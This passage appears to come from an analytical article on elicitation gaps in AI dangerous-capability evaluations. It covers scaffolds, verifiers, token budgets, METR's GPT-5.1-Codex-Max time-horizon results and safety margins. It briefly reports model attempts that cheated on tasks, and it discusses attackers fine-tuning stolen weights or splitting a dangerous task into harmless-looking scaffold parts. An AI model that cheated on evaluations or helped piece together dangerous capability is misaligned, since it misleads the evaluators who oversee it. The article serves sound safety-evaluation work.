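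Qian and colleagues describe scaffolding as a way to recover competence that the model has but doesn't use. They point out that gains were larger where the plain score left more room for improvement, with a correlation of 0.75. That pattern would also appear if the model contributed nothing. Suppose a program scores 90% on every benchmark without calling the model. Its gain over a plain score B is 0.9 − B, and the room for improvement is 1 − B, so the two are perfectly correlated.

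Scaffolds could also lower the score of a model that was already doing well. When five of the builders wrote scaffolds for the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, its score fell in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark. Nearly all of its average 11-point gain came from BigToM, the benchmark that was easiest to turn into code.

### Checks that an evaluator can run

Each of these checks tests a different reason why a flat score might be misleading:

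| Check | If the score rises | If it stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the missing information | The model can do the rest of the task, so a scaffold that finds the information should help | The model has another problem or can't use the information |
| Supply a perfect verifier and sample many answers | The model can produce right answers but can't reliably pick them out | Right answers are absent or very rare |
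| Extend the token budget | The earlier score was too low | More budget doesn't help, provided the model used it |
| Try dissimilar scaffolds | The first scaffold was hiding capability | The limit probably doesn't come from the scaffold |
| Retest on the next model | The task is solvable, and the older model was the likely problem | The task may be faulty, or both models may share the limit |

The added information must not include the answer, and the evaluator should also test filler text of the same length, as Huang and colleagues did with their lists of reachable facts.

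A perfect verifier works badly for questions with only a few plausible answers, because a model can guess the right one. For longer answers, failure proves more when there are more samples. If 25 independent attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 11%, so a user with a verifier and a few dozen attempts might well succeed.

Evaluations should record how the model used its budget. A plateau is weak evidence of a small elicitation gap if most runs stopped early because the model was repeating itself, as happened on SWE-Bench Pro.

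The next model is most useful for finding methods to try on the old one. If it succeeds at a task the old model failed, the evaluator can run the old model with the same prompt or scaffold. If the old model improves, earlier tests missed an elicitation gap. If it still fails, the difference is probably in the weights.

METR ran several such checks in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its main measure was again the time horizon:

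| Condition | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min (95% interval: 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting attempts that cheated as successes | 3 h 50 min |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on slightly different tasks | Under 1 h |
| Best result on each task from any model tested | About 10 h |

The model also had up to 32 million tokens per attempt, but going beyond 5 million made only a modest difference. Faulty tasks therefore hid more capability than the choice of scaffold did, which is a reason to read failed transcripts before building an elaborate scaffold. METR calculated the 10-hour figure to see how high a score its tasks could register, not to estimate the model's capability. The figure uses the result of whichever agent happened to do best on each task, selected after the fact.

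METR alone couldn't test the third premise, because OpenAI may have methods that outsiders don't know about. METR asked OpenAI for an assurance that the company had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI gave this assurance, but METR did not verify it.

### Two tasks with different outcomes

DeepSeek-R1 probably has a small elicitation gap on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi if it has to write out every move without tools. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt didn't help, and the model left much of its token budget unused. A perfect verifier would add little. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, while ten disks take 1,023. At the same error rate per move, its chance of success would be

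0.182^(1,023/255) ≈ 0.1%,

so a user would need more than 900 attempts on average. The obstacle also seems specific to the model, since Gemini 3 Pro later made at least 200 correct moves in a row on a stacking task.

The dissimilar-scaffold check gives a different result, because models could already solve larger puzzles by writing a program. Even a scaffold that only checked each move might help a lot, because DeepSeek-R1's score on eight disks implies about one mistake in 150 moves. The elicitation gap is therefore small for prompts and for repeated sampling of whole answers, but probably large for scaffolds in general.

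A small gap is unlikely on the 71 hacking challenges that the UK AI Security Institute used, because all ten models were still improving as their budgets approached the maximum, which was as high as 50 million tokens. The budget check is enough to reject a small gap, whatever the other four checks would show. A small gap is supported only if all five checks come out flat, and even then only for the methods the evaluator tried.

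### What this means for safety margins

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release. A safety margin is the distance between the measured result and the level considered dangerous. The example protocol in METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* includes guidance on allowing for elicitation gaps. In its 2024 study, METR gives two reasons for a margin: the developer may improve the model's performance before the next evaluation, and outsiders may do so too, especially if they steal the weights.

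Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available enhancements and still treating the result as a lower bound. Testers can build in a margin by lowering the bar for success. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the danger threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A 10% success rate gives an attacker who can recognise success a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

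The right margin depends on what an attacker can change. If people can reach the model only through a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning, flat results across prompts, budgets and varied scaffolds are a reason for a smaller margin. Those results are much less reassuring if the weights are public or could be stolen. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to Davidson and colleagues, so many more people can afford it. METR's 26-point gain from training is a poor estimate of how much they could add, because it was measured from a raw model, and a released model already has most of that training. To find out, the evaluator would have to fine-tune the finished model on the dangerous task.

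The same logic applies to tools and to help from stronger models. A flat score on a test without code execution is little assurance about what an attacker who can run code could do. If a stronger model refuses the dangerous task but will write harmless-looking parts of a scaffold, the relevant capability is what both models and the scaffold can do together. In assessing that risk, it doesn't matter whether the scaffold drew the capability out of the weaker model or supplied it.

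A benchmark score is a lower bound on what the same model could achieve on the same test with better elicitation, but it can also overstate how the model would do in messier conditions. METR treats its benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what agents can do in the real world for this second reason. It has found that agents that solve hour-long programming tasks can still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. An evaluator who relies on this overstatement to offset poor elicitation needs evidence that it applies to the dangerous task, since hacking, for example, can resemble a benchmark quite closely.

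For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered even 20 hours too low to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying (AI systems greatly speeding up AI research or surviving independently of people). The largest correction from its checks on faulty tasks and cheating raised the measured time horizon by 42%, while reaching 20 hours would have taken a sevenfold increase. A 42% error from elicitation would therefore not have changed the conclusion. If the danger level had been four hours, the same checks would not have settled whether the model was below it.
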